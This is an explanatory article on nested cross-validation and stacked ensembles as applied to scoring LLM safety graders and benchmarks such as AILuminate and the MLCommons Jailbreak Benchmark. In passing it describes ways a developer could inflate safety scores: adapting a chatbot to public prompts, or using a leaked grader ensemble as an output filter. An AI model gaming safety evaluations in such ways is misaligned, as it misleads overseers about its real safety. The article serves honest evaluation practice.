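# Nested cross-validation and the honest reporting of AI safety evaluation scores

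## How stacked ensembles are fitted and scored

Nested cross-validation scores a predictive model when the same data must also be used to choose the model's settings. Ordinary cross-validation splits a data set into parts, called folds, fits the model on all folds but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been left out once. The nested version runs one such loop inside another, using the inner loop to choose the settings and the outer loop only to score the outcome on items that had no influence on the choice.

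This procedure solves a problem that arises in safety evaluations of AI systems. In a typical evaluation, a team sends prompts to a model and has a grader label each response as safe or unsafe. The grader is often a second language model, or a group of them, because people are too slow and expensive to read every response. People label a sample instead, and the team uses their labels to judge how far it can trust the grader. The same labels are also the obvious material for improving the grader.

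Suppose a team has 200 human-labelled responses and four graders, each of which gives every response a probability of being unsafe. The team searches for the weighted average of the four that best matches the human labels, finds one that agrees with them on 94% of the responses, and reports 94% accuracy. On the next 200 responses, this weighted average will probably do worse, because the weights were partly fitted to chance patterns in the first 200. Statisticians who combine predictive models with learned weights faced this problem long before anyone used language models as graders, and they have a standard remedy. It is less clear whether the remedy works for AI evaluations, where retraining the model under test is often infeasible and teams may use one test set for many versions of it.

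### Learning the weights

Stacking combines several predictors, called base models, by training a second-level model, the meta-learner, to weight them. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced the idea and illustrated it with a toy problem in which the right answer is the sum of three numbers and the data are five solved examples. Each example is set aside in turn while two base models train on the other four and then predict its answer. The two predictions and the right answer form one row of a new data set. The meta-learner trains on the resulting five rows, learning what the right answer tends to be for a given pair of predictions. Both base models are then retrained on all five examples, and their predictions for a new question go to the meta-learner, which produces the final answer.

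Choosing the best model by cross-validation is a special case of stacking in which the meta-learner can only pass on one base model's guess unchanged, and picks the model with the smallest error on the new data set. Plain averaging is another special case, in which the meta-learner ignores the data and averages the guesses. So a team that tries sixteen grader prompts and keeps the best one is also stacking, in Wolpert's sense, with a very crude meta-learner, and has the same scoring problem as a team that fits weights.

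Wolpert conceded that much of the craft was still "black art", including the choice of meta-learner. In the short history given by Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*, the statistician Leo Breiman settled the practical version in 1996: fit the weights by least squares and forbid negative ones. With $M$ base models $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_M$, the ensemble's prediction for an item $x$ is

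$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat w_m\,\hat f_m(x),\qquad \hat w_m\ge 0,$$

and most current software also makes the weights sum to 1. Breiman wanted a constraint because base models that aim at the same target give highly correlated predictions, and unconstrained weights on correlated predictions overfit. As Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, recount, Breiman's explanation for the success of non-negative weights that sum to 1 was that they keep the ensemble's prediction between the lowest and the highest base prediction. Breiman did not in fact impose the sum. The fitted weights came out close to 1 in total anyway.

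In *Super Learner*, a tutorial for epidemiologists, Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026) simulate 500 people with and without a disease and fit an ensemble of three base models on 400 of them. The base models are a penalised logistic regression, a random forest, and a constant that predicts the average disease rate. The meta-learner assigns them weights of 0.685, 0.315 and 0. For the first person in the held-out hundred, the regression gives a disease probability of 0.253 and the forest 0.057, so the ensemble gives 0.685 × 0.253 + 0.315 × 0.057 = 0.191. A panel of graders works the same way, with "unsafe" in place of "diseased". It helps if the graders supply probabilities. In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten got their best results when the meta-learner received the base models' confidence as well as their predicted classes.

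*Super Learner* (van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, 2007) gave the method its other name, super learner, and a guarantee. The guarantee compares the super learner with an imaginary analyst who knows the true distribution of the data and picks the best weights available. With bounded outcomes and a finite grid of candidate weights, the super learner's excess error is on average at most slightly more than this analyst's, plus a term that shrinks like $(\log n)/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. In one of the paper's simulations, five base models were trained on 500 observations and tested on 10,000 new ones. The best base model had 0.22 times the squared error of a simple linear regression, and the ensemble had 0.20 times. But on the tutorial's 100 held-out cases, the penalised regression alone separated sick from healthy slightly better than the ensemble did.

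### The fitting leak and the scoring leak

Information about the labels can escape into a stacked ensemble's results at two points, and people often confuse them.

The weights of a stacked ensemble are fitted to the base models' predictions, and the easiest predictions to get are those for the items the base models were trained on. Fitting to these predictions favours models that memorise. Wolpert points out that a look-up table learns any noiseless data set perfectly, since it stores each answer and repeats it. If an ensemble includes such a table and its weights are fitted on the stored items, the meta-learner will give the table all the weight, although it is useless on new items. Real base models are less extreme, but the bias is in the same direction. Chen and colleagues consider a series of regression models, each containing the one before, and note that minimising error on the training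 data puts all the weight on the largest model. This problem, called the fitting leak, damages the ensemble itself because it produces bad weights.

Out-of-fold predictions prevent label leakage when the ensemble weights are fitted. The analyst splits the data into folds, fits each base model on all folds but one, predicts the items in the remaining fold, and repeats this for every fold. Each item then has one prediction from each base model, fitted without that item's label. Van der Laan and colleagues fit the weights on these predictions, then refit every base model on the full data and apply the weights to the refitted models. Any preparatory step that uses labels must also be kept within the training folds. An analyst may drop an input variable beforehand because an expert thinks it irrelevant, but Phillips and colleagues insist that dropping variables for their weak association with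 the outcome must be repeated inside each training set.

Under this rule, a grader needs out-of-fold treatment if it was fine-tuned on some of the 200 labelled responses or if its prompt quotes some of them as examples, because it has already been exposed to those labels. An off-the-shelf model whose prompt was written before the labels existed has not been exposed to any of them, so its 200 predictions can be used as they are.

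The scoring leak occurs when an ensemble's weights are chosen to minimise error on the 200 rows of out-of-fold predictions and that same error is reported as the ensemble's score. The base models did not train on the labels of the items they predicted, but the weights were fitted to those labels, so the reported error partly reflects luck. The leak distorts the score without making the ensemble worse. The large-sample guarantee does not prevent this, because it concerns how well the chosen ensemble predicts new items, not whether the minimised cross-validation error is a fair estimate of that performance. Closing the leak requires scoring the ensemble on labels that were not used to fit the weights, either from an outer loop or from fresh data.

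*Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) isolates the scoring leak. The study combined six standard classifiers in several ways to predict the clinical outcome of 145 neuroblastoma patients from three kinds of genetic measurement. All the base predictions were out-of-fold, which prevented the fitting leak. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the ensemble ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), first on the rows used to fit the combination and then under nested cross-validation.

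| Combining rule | Copy number data | Microarray data | RNA sequencing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, nothing fitted | 0.76, then 0.76 | 0.89, then 0.89 | 0.89, then 0.89 |
| Non-negative least-squares weights | 0.78, then 0.76 | 0.89, then 0.88 | 0.91, then 0.89 |
| Best single classifier | 0.78, then 0.75 | 0.89, then 0.87 | 0.90, then 0.88 |

These figures have a typical error of 0.01 to 0.02, so no single cell is strong evidence, but the overall pattern fits the argument. The plain average has no weights to fit, and its score does not drop under nested cross-validation. The scores of both rules that learn from the labels drop slightly every time, and choosing among only six classifiers lowers the score at least as much as fitting six weights. The ranking also changes on the copy number data, where the plain average looks worst on the reused rows but is joint best under nested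 cross-validation.

In one case from the same paper, scoring on reused rows underestimated performance. On synthetic data with 200 observations, least-squares weights scored 0.829 on the reused rows, 0.814 under nested cross-validation and 0.851 on fresh data. The reused-row score was too low because the base classifiers behind it had each trained on nine tenths of the data, while the final ones trained on all of it. Cutting the training set for the fresh-data test to the same nine tenths lowered the fresh-data score to 0.827. Base models that still improve steeply with more data can therefore hide the optimism from the scoring leak or turn it into an underestimate. A team with fixed graders should not count on this, because its graders learn nothing from the 200 labels. More labels improve only the weights, so very little offsets the optimism.

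### The nested algorithm

Everything the analyst did with the labels counts as part of fitting a stacked ensemble, so the outer loop repeats all of it without the items used for scoring. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) state the general principle that choosing a model is part of fitting it and must be repeated for every new sample.

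1. Cut the labelled items into $V$ outer folds. Items that belong together, such as several responses to one prompt, go into the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside. No later step may use its labels until step 6.
3. Cut the remaining items into inner folds, and collect out-of-fold predictions from every base model.
4. Fit the weights on those predictions. Make any other choice that depends on labels here as well, for example the probability above which a response counts as unsafe.
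5. Refit the base models on all the remaining items and combine them with the weights from step 4.
6. Score this ensemble on the fold set aside.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each outer fold and average the $V$ scores. The average is the figure to report.
8. Run steps 3 to 5 once more on the complete data. This gives the ensemble to use.

In Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez's example, the 400 training items are split into five outer folds of 80. Each round fits the entire super learner, including the inner loop, on 320 items and scores it on the other 80. The ensemble's mean squared error across the five rounds is 0.1584, against 0.1593 for the penalised regression alone, a difference far smaller than the standard error of either. In the founding paper, van der Laan and colleagues had already used both fresh data and outer folds. In their simulations, they could generate thousands of new observations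 for scoring. For two real data sets, on diabetes and on HIV drug resistance, they wrapped the whole procedure in ten outer folds and called the result an "honest" estimate. By that estimate, the ensemble only equalled the best base model on the diabetes data, but its squared error on the HIV data was 13% lower than the best base model's.

Scoring a stacked ensemble with nested cross-validation takes many training runs. With ten inner folds, each base model is trained ten times for its out-of-fold predictions and once more for the refit in step 5. Repeating these 11 runs for each of ten outer folds makes 110, and fitting the final ensemble adds another 11.

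A tempting shortcut computes the out-of-fold predictions once and then cross-validates only the meta-learner. This leaves a gap. Suppose items 7 and 12 sit in different folds. The label of item 7 helped to train the base models that made the prediction for item 12, so a meta-learner that trains on item 12's row and then faces item 7 has had indirect contact with the answer. *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* found this shortcut often too favourable. On the synthetic data with 200 observations, choosing the best single classifier scored 0.807 by the shortcut and 0.794 with full nesting. (The paper's own proposal, a bootstrap correction, is a cheaper substitute for the outer loop.)

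For the four fixed graders, though, the shortcut is the same as the full procedure. The base models never use the labels, so there is nothing to retrain, and held-out labels cannot influence the weights indirectly. The team runs the graders once on the 200 responses. Each round then fits four weights on 160 or 180 rows and tests them on the rest, which takes a fraction of a second. If the team also tunes a setting for fitting the weights, such as how strongly to penalise uneven weights, that choice needs its own inner loop over the same 160 or 180 rows.

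### How large the optimism is

A short calculation gives the size of selection bias, the expected gap between a chosen option's score on the data that chose it and its score on fresh data. Take $K$ options that are all equally good, with true accuracy $p$, and score each on $n$ labelled items. Each score is roughly $p+\sigma Z_k$, where $Z_k$ is a standard normal variable and

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

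is the standard error. The team keeps the option with the highest score. On fresh data that option still has accuracy $p$, since all of them do. Its reported score is on average $p$ plus $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of the $Z_k$. If the errors are independent, then

$$\text{selection bias}=\sigma\,m_K,\qquad m_K=E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]=K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz,$$

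with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

With a true accuracy of 0.90 and 200 items, the panel's standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/200}$, or 2.1 percentage points. For 16 options, $m_K$ is about 1.77, so the bias is about 3.75 points. A team that tries 16 equally good weightings and reports the best will on average report nearly 94% for a panel whose true accuracy is 90%. The overstatement is more serious in terms of errors, because the reported error rate is about 6% and the real one is 10%. The normal approximation slightly overstates the bias here, by about 0.15 points, because a measured accuracy near the top of the scale can fall further below the true value than above it.

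Independence is the less realistic assumption. All 16 options face the same 200 responses, and a response that fools one weighting of four graders tends to fool the others. Suppose every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. Each error then splits into a shared part, with weight $\sqrt{\rho}$, and a private part, with weight $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together and cannot affect which one wins, so only the private part contributes:

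$$\text{selection bias}=\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K.$$

At $\rho=0.75$, the square root is one half and the bias falls to about 1.9 points. A correlation of 0.75 means that when one option gets a response wrong, another gets the same response wrong 77.5% of the time. Any two options then differ in correctness on only about 9 of the 200 responses, which seems realistic for small variations on one panel.

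| Options tried | Expected maximum | Bias, independent errors | Bias, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.75 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 points | 2.7 points |

The bias grows quickly over the first few options and slowly after that, because the expected maximum never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. For a given set of errors, the bias is largest when all options are equally good. If some options are truly better, part of the winner's lead is real, and its error cannot exceed the largest error among the options.

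Weights that vary continuously do not come in a countable list of options, so they need a different calculation. Let the meta-learner fit $d$ weights by unconstrained least squares to $n$ labels, each with independent noise of variance $s^2$. Hold the inputs fixed, which here means the same $n$ rows of grader predictions. Least squares projects the labels onto a space of $d$ dimensions. Because the fit absorbs the noise in those $d$ directions, the average squared error on the labels that trained it is

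$$B+s^2\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right),$$

where $B$ is whatever error remains because no weighting of these graders is exactly right. Now imagine that people label the same items again, with fresh noise. The fit still contains the old noise in $d$ directions, which has become plain error, and the average squared error is

$$B+s^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n}\right).$$

The term $B$ cancels, and the expected gap is

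$$\frac{2\,d\,s^2}{n}.$$

Enlarging the panel to seven graders, with $d=7$ and $n=200$, makes the gap $0.07\,s^2$. If the panel is otherwise right, so that $B=0$, the reported error averages $0.965\,s^2$ and the fresh error $1.035\,s^2$. With the original four weights, the gap is $0.04\,s^2$. Both gaps are modest, and doubling the number of labels halves them. Testing on new items, rather than on new labels for the old items, would widen the gap a little. Constraining the weights to be non-negative usually narrows it.

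The formula assumes that the base models were not fitted to the same labels. When they were, the correction is harder to calculate. Chen and colleagues derive it for their sequence of nested regressions, where a known correction removes the bias in the training error if the weights are fixed in advance. When the weights are chosen from the data, that correction is too small, and the shortfall depends on how many base models receive a nonzero weight. An analyst who corrects for the complexity of every base model, but not for the search over weights, still reports too favourable a number.

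### The returned configuration and the tuning procedure

The word "accuracy" in the team's report could refer to two quantities. One is how accurate the team's final configuration, with its four graders, four weights and threshold, is on fresh responses. The other is the average accuracy of the tuning procedure, which the team would find by repeatedly drawing 200 new responses, having them labelled, and using the same procedure to turn them into a configuration.

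*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes the risk of a fitted model from the risk of the algorithm that produced it. The model's risk, $R(\hat f_n)$, is its expected loss on a new item after being fitted to $n$ items. The algorithm's risk, $E[R(\hat f_n)]$, is the average of that loss over all the training sets the algorithm might have received. Luo and Barber find that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable, for instance by claiming that logistic regression works well on a problem and then citing a held-out test of a single fitted model, which evaluates only that model.

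Nested cross-validation evaluates the fitting procedure and never scores the configuration from step 8. In the epidemiology tutorial, the penalised regression received a weight between 0.694 and 0.819 in each of the five outer rounds, but 0.685 in the run on all 400 items. The reported average describes five other ensembles built by the same procedure as the delivered one, each fitted on a fifth less data.

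One might hope that the average is at least informative about the delivered model, since it comes from the same data. For ordinary least squares it tells surprisingly little. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that under the standard linear model with normal noise, once the inputs are given, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. If the noise in this particular data set happened to produce an unusually bad fit, the cross-validation score will show no trace of it. The theorem covers linear regression only, though earlier work had noticed the same weak relationship elsewhere. (Bates and colleagues also propose something they call nested cross-validation. It is a method for getting wider and more truthful error bars around a cross-validation score, and it has nothing to do with tuning.)

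The two remedies for the scoring leak measure different things. A fresh set of labelled responses gives an unbiased score for the configuration, but doesn't show whether the team was lucky in its 200 development labels and would get a worse panel next time. The outer loop averages over such luck, but only approximately, because its training sets overlap heavily. Luo and Barber show that doing better is hard, because any test that treats the algorithm as a black box has very limited power to certify the average performance at $n$ items unless the analyst has many times $n$ items. Assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the data change its output little, helps only when the output hardly varies at all. A team with 200 labels can therefore estimate how well its weighting rule does with 200 labels, but cannot prove much about that performance without further assumptions.

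Whether a safety report should score the fitted configuration or the rule used to fit it depends on how the company will use the panel. If the company will freeze the panel and use it for a year, the configuration's accuracy matters, and the company can measure it directly with a few hundred fresh labels. A company that refits the weights for every new model release is asking readers to trust the rule, and a fresh-data score for this month's weights applies only to those weights.

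## What gets tuned in a safety evaluation

The team with 200 labels tuned only its panel of graders. A full safety evaluation has more adjustable parts, and tuning any of them on the data used to compute a score can make that score too favourable. The tested system writes the responses, the grader labels them, and a composite score combines the labels into one figure. The table shows what a nested rerun would have to redo for each part and what it could leave unchanged.

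| Part | Data that can choose it | What a rerun must redo | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: weights, thresholds, combining rule | Human labels on responses | The fitting of all three | The graders' stored outputs |
| Grader: membership and prompt wording | Human labels on responses | The choice among candidates | Stored outputs of every candidate, including rejected ones |
| Grader: fine-tuning | Human labels on responses | The fine-tuning | The model before fine-tuning |
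| Tested system: system prompt, tools, filters | Scores on development prompts | The search over settings | The model's own weights |
| Tested system: model version | Scores of earlier versions | Training, and the decisions behind it | Almost nothing |
| Composite: weights on hazards or tasks | Scores of the tested systems | The choice of weights | All responses and labels |

### AILuminate's grader and prompts

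AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium. It covers twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation and unqualified medical or legal advice. The chatbot gives a single response to each prompt, and an ensemble of language models labels the response as violating or not violating a written standard. The score is the percentage of responses labeled as violating. MLCommons converts this score into a grade by comparing the chatbot with a reference system.

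*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built the ensemble for version 1.0. The candidates were guard models, which are language models trained to spot unsafe text, and general-purpose models such as Llama and Mistral. MLCommons fine-tuned some members and wrote grading prompts for others. For the fine-tuning, it collected several chatbots' responses to practice prompts and hired two companies to label them. Three raters judged each response, and the majority decided its label.

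Each grader's verdict then passes through an adjustable threshold based on entropy, a measure of how undecided the grader is. If the grader gives a response probability $p_c$ of belonging to class $c$, safe or unsafe, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c.$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, a grader that puts 95% on one class has an entropy of 0.20, and one that puts 60% on it has 0.67. Ghosh and colleagues do not spell out the exact rule, but a natural version would accept a "safe" verdict only when the entropy is below a cutoff. This is equivalent to a probability threshold, since a cutoff of 0.50 accepts "safe" only from a grader that is at least 80% sure. A higher cutoff lets more responses through as safe, which reduces false-unsafe errors but adds false-safe ones. Whoever sets the cutoff needs labelled responses to measure this tradeoff.

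A combining rule turns the separate verdicts into one label. MLCommons considered several rules and prioritized a low false-safe rate and repeatable results. It keeps the rule, the exact models and the fine-tuning data secret, because a developer who had the ensemble could use it as an output filter and get a perfect score for a chatbot that isn't perfectly safe. In stacking terms, the ensemble has base models trained on labels and a meta-learner selected from a list, so it is open to both the fitting leak and the scoring leak.

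MLCommons divides the prompts more clearly. It gathered more than twice as many as it needed and split them into a practice test and a hidden official test. Each test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard, drawn at random from the same pool. Ghosh and colleagues published a tenth of the practice set and offered the rest on request, though the MLCommons benchmark page now lists all 12,000 practice prompts as public. Published grades come only from the official set. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. A chatbot that does clearly worse on newly introduced prompts than on old ones has probably been adapted to the old ones.

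The fine-tuning labels come from practice prompts, so the fine-tuned graders have not trained on responses to the official prompts. This prevents one kind of leakage. However, the prompts were split at random and three core suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of them, so a chatbot adapted to the suppliers' writing style will do well on both the practice and official sets.

### What the grader's error rates rest on

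Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They use the ensemble's false-safe and false-unsafe rates to put upper and lower bounds on a chatbot's score. But they publish neither rate, and they do not state whether they measured the rates on separate labelled responses from those they used to tune the ensemble. If they used the same responses for both, the measured rates are probably too low and the bounds too narrow. Even the rough size of the false-unsafe rate is unclear, because they describe it in the main text as high, a consequence of keeping the false-safe rate low, but mark a low rate of wrongly rejected responses as achieved in an appendix checklist.

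An error rate meant for next year's chatbots should be measured on chatbots that contributed nothing to the tuning. Holding out some labelled responses from the chatbots used in tuning would not be enough. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the graders face known prompts but unknown responses, and their checklist includes the risk that an ensemble tuned on some systems' failures will not generalise to new systems. In nested cross-validation, each outer fold would therefore leave out whole chatbots, for the same reason that all responses to one prompt belong in one fold.

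The separation between practice and official prompts was weaker in a later AILuminate benchmark, the Jailbreak Benchmark, which tests whether chatbots stay safe when users disguise harmful requests. For the draft version, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) took their prompts from AILuminate's practice set and their grader from "an improved subset" of the version 1.0 ensemble. According to MLCommons, the baseline score used 1,200 of these prompts. Some graders may therefore have been trained on other chatbots' responses to the same prompts used for scoring.

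This time MLCommons did publish error rates: 17.1% false-safe and 29.7% false-unsafe. Errors of this size can dominate a score. If the rates hold for a chatbot that truly gives unsafe responses to 10% of prompts, the measured figure will average

$$0.10\times 0.829+0.90\times 0.297=0.35.$$

Most of that 35% is false alarms. If tuning had made the false-unsafe rate look two percentage points lower than it is, a reader who corrected for the published rate would still attribute 1.8 points of grader error to the chatbot.

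In the newest version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight open-weight chatbots, with AILuminate Safety v1.4 as the baseline. They calibrated their ensemble of graders against human labels. Any labelled responses used to adjust the ensemble are a development set, so an error rate computed on them would be subject to the scoring leak.

Selection bias especially affects the false-safe rate, because only truly unsafe responses count towards it. Suppose a benchmark's developers have 860 labelled responses, of which a fifth, or 172, are unsafe, and choose among 16 ensembles that all have a true false-safe rate of 17%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. By the earlier formula for selection bias, the lowest of the 16 would average about 12% if the errors were independent, and about 14.5% if they had a correlation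 of 0.75. Overall accuracy would be less distorted because it uses all 860 labels. The problem is harder to fix for chatbots with good safety training, since they produce few unsafe responses to label.

Maple and colleagues report that the average unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. If the grader had a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, false alarms alone would have pushed the plain-prompt average above 11.08%. So unless the figure already corrects for grader error, either the new ensemble raises far fewer false alarms or the error rates depend heavily on which responses people label. Maple and colleagues also found that language-model graders still tended to label safe responses unsafe.

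Human labels can depend on the grader they are supposed to check. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) validated three automated graders on 600 human-labelled responses. Where the graders and the people disagreed, the researchers had the response relabelled blind and then settled on a final label. The graders matched the final labels on 89.0% of the responses, with a false-safe rate of 23.6% and a false-unsafe rate of 2.3%.

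With two possible labels, this procedure can only raise agreement, since nobody rechecks the responses on which the grader and people agreed. The resulting error is small if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose a grader has a true accuracy of 90% and people mislabel 5% of responses. They agree on 86% at first, and a perfect second look at the disagreements raises this to 90.5%, much closer to the true 90%. But if people mislabel 30% of the responses that the grader gets wrong, because the same disguises fool both, the final figure is 93%. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements would show how often both are wrong.

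The wording of the policy a grader reads is another setting. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave graders the same records of AI agents at work but reworded the safety policy. Rewrites that three annotators had certified as preserving the meaning reversed up to 9.1% of a grader's verdicts, beyond the share that changed when the grader repeated the task. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess reversals under the meaning-preserving rewrites.

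A team that tries 16 equivalent wordings and keeps the one that best matches its labels is therefore choosing partly by luck. If each wording has a true accuracy of 90% and any two differ on 9.1% of verdicts, their errors have a correlation of about 0.49. On 200 labels, the best of the 16 would look about 2.7 points too accurate. The 9.1% figure is the highest of the measured reversal rates, and choosing among wordings would inflate accuracy much less for a grader as consistent as the larger model.

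### Dividing the labels for a panel of graders

In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) divide the human labels for a grader panel into blocks with separate uses. They use the selection block to propose orders in which to add graders to the panel, and the fitting block to fit the rules that turn the graders' outputs into a prediction. They then use the validation block to choose among the fitted candidates, which differ in their graders and in their type of rule. Their experiments add a research test block, used only to score the winner. For LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following, the four blocks had 100, up to 300, 100 and 200 items, in that order. Zhu and colleagues repeated each split 30 times. Many comparisons appeared twice in their data, with the two answers in opposite orders, and they always kept both copies in the same block.

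The validation block must be large enough for the number of candidates, $C$. The argument takes two standard steps. For one fitted candidate whose loss on each item lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that its average loss on $n$ items is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $C$ candidates, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most $C$ times larger. Setting the total equal to a small $\delta$ and solving gives

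$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2C/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the winner's true loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the winner's estimated loss may be too low by up to $\varepsilon$ and the best candidate's too high by up to $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, the error scales as $\sqrt{\log C/n}$.

In the study, this scale was 0.101 for 21 candidates and 300 validation items. Doubling the candidates to 42 raised it only to 0.112, while cutting the validation items to 100 raised it to 0.174. Adding candidates therefore increases the scale less than shrinking the validation block does. However, the scale describes a worst case and is a poor estimate of the actual error. For 16 options and 200 labels it is 0.118, or 11.8 points, about three times the 3.75 points that the normal calculation gave for equally good options with independent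 errors.

Zhu and colleagues used the blocks to compare simple weighting rules with full joint tables. The simple rules included averages, weights based on each grader's reliability, and the regression-based stacking described earlier. A joint table keeps a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts, so it can capture, for example, that one grader is reliable only when another disagrees with it. But seven graders that can each answer "A", "B" or "tie" produce $3^7$, or 2,187, combinations, far too many to estimate from a few hundred labels.

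Simple weighting had the lower mean squared error in 16 of 20 combinations of data set and label budget, and in 11 of those 16 the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The widest gap was on LLMBar with 300 fitting labels, where simple weighting's error was 0.183 and the table's was 0.204. The table had the lower error in the other four combinations, but the intervals all included zero. The table also did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on the joint pattern of six graders, where its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the fitting labels covered all the patterns.

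The 20 cases come from four general benchmarks covering preferred answers, instruction following, summary quality and chat preferences. Applying the result to safety graders is an extrapolation, although two smaller pieces of evidence support it. In a check on JailbreakBench safety labels with all seven graders, 21% of the test items had a combination of verdicts missing from the labels used for fitting, compared with 3% for a mathematics task and 5% for a coding task. Also on JailbreakBench, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, got a squared error of 0.107 by stacking seven graders, against 0.118 for the best single grader and 0.129 for a flat panel of all seven. They too used one part of the data to choose which graders to call and another to report results.

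Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing labels between selection, fitting and validation in a 1:2:1 ratio by default. A team with 200 labels would use 50, 100 and 50, leaving none for an unbiased score. The validation block cannot provide one because the team used it to pick the winner, so the team would need a fourth block or an outer loop around all three. If the team has already settled on four graders and one type of rule, it can skip selection and validation and keep those labels for scoring.

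### Settings and versions of the tested system

A safety score usually applies to a model together with its system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), tools, filters and sampling settings. For instance, MLCommons lists a French-language grade of "Very Good" for Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation, so the grade partly reflects the moderation. The AILuminate rules therefore require an advertised system to have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested one. A developer who adds a new system prompt to a tested system must present the changed system as untested.

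Suppose a developer, without retraining the model, tries four system prompts with four filter settings, scores all 16 combinations on the 12,000 practice prompts, and picks the one with the fewest violations. If every combination has a true violation rate of 2%, the standard error of each measured rate is 0.13 percentage points, and the winner's measured rate will be too low by at most about 0.23 points on average. For a single hazard, with only 1,000 prompts, choosing the best of the 16 gives a bias of up to 0.78 points, more than a third of the true rate. An official run of the chosen combination removes this bias, because the developer didn't use the official prompts to choose it.

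A new model version is harder to deal with. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models benchmarked across the AILuminate family. Testing many models is harmless in itself, because one developer's result does not inflate another's unless the second developer learns something from it. Adaptive reuse begins when a developer sees that version 1 did badly on, say, privacy, works on privacy, and submits version 2 to the same prompts.

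Goel and colleagues recommend a very similar cycle, in which companies retest after every model update, track their grades over time, make release depend on the results, and take corrective action when the drop in safety under attack exceeds a set limit. This is sensible risk management, but it makes the benchmark part of the tuning procedure from the second version onwards. To redo that procedure inside an outer fold, the company would have to retrain version 2 without the results on the held-out prompts, and its staff would have to make their decisions again as if they had never seen those results.

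MLCommons does not let developers run the official test on demand, and it compares results on old and new prompts. Its licence forbids training on the sample prompts, although the checklist from version 1.0 shows no signed agreements with developers to back this up. A developer can still learn from a published grade, but these measures limit how often that can happen and give MLCommons a chance of noticing the effect.

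### Weights and exclusions in the composite score

AILuminate's overall score counts every response equally. Each of the twelve hazards has 1,000 prompts, so each gets a weight of one twelfth. The design of the prompt set determines these weights, so there are none to fit. Some leaderboards instead let users choose among many weightings.

The reference system behind the grades does depend on test results. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring chatbots with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores. A chatbot can get into this pair partly by luck, which makes the reference look too safe and every comparison with it slightly too harsh. The effect on the overall grade is small. If ten equally safe candidates had a true violation rate of 5% and independent errors, the second-lowest rate measured on 12,000 prompts would average about 4.8%.

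Choosing which items to count can matter more. Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but left one out of the quantitative results because of a limitation in the grader. They also chose their 264 starting prompts partly by screening how chatbots responded to them. If the baseline rate includes those screening responses, it is measured on the same data used to select the prompts, and it needs fresh responses instead.

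Leaving out a whole hazard can create a bias that nested cross-validation does not remove. The AILuminate standard allows users to drop two categories, sexual content and specialised advice, where they do not matter for the application. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 2% of prompts in ten hazards, 8% in sexual content and 5% in specialised advice. Its overall rate is 2.75%, or 2% without the two weak categories. If the developer drops them after seeing the results, nested cross-validation and fresh prompts will both still give about 2%, because that is the chatbot's true rate on the remaining ten hazards. The bias comes from the choice of hazards, and a reader can detect it only by knowing which ones the developer meant to include before the test.

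## Rerunning all the tuning inside outer folds

If a developer drops a hazard after seeing the results, no data split can correct the score. Weights, thresholds and grader prompts are easier to handle because a team selects them using labels, and it can repeat the selection without the labels used to compute the score.

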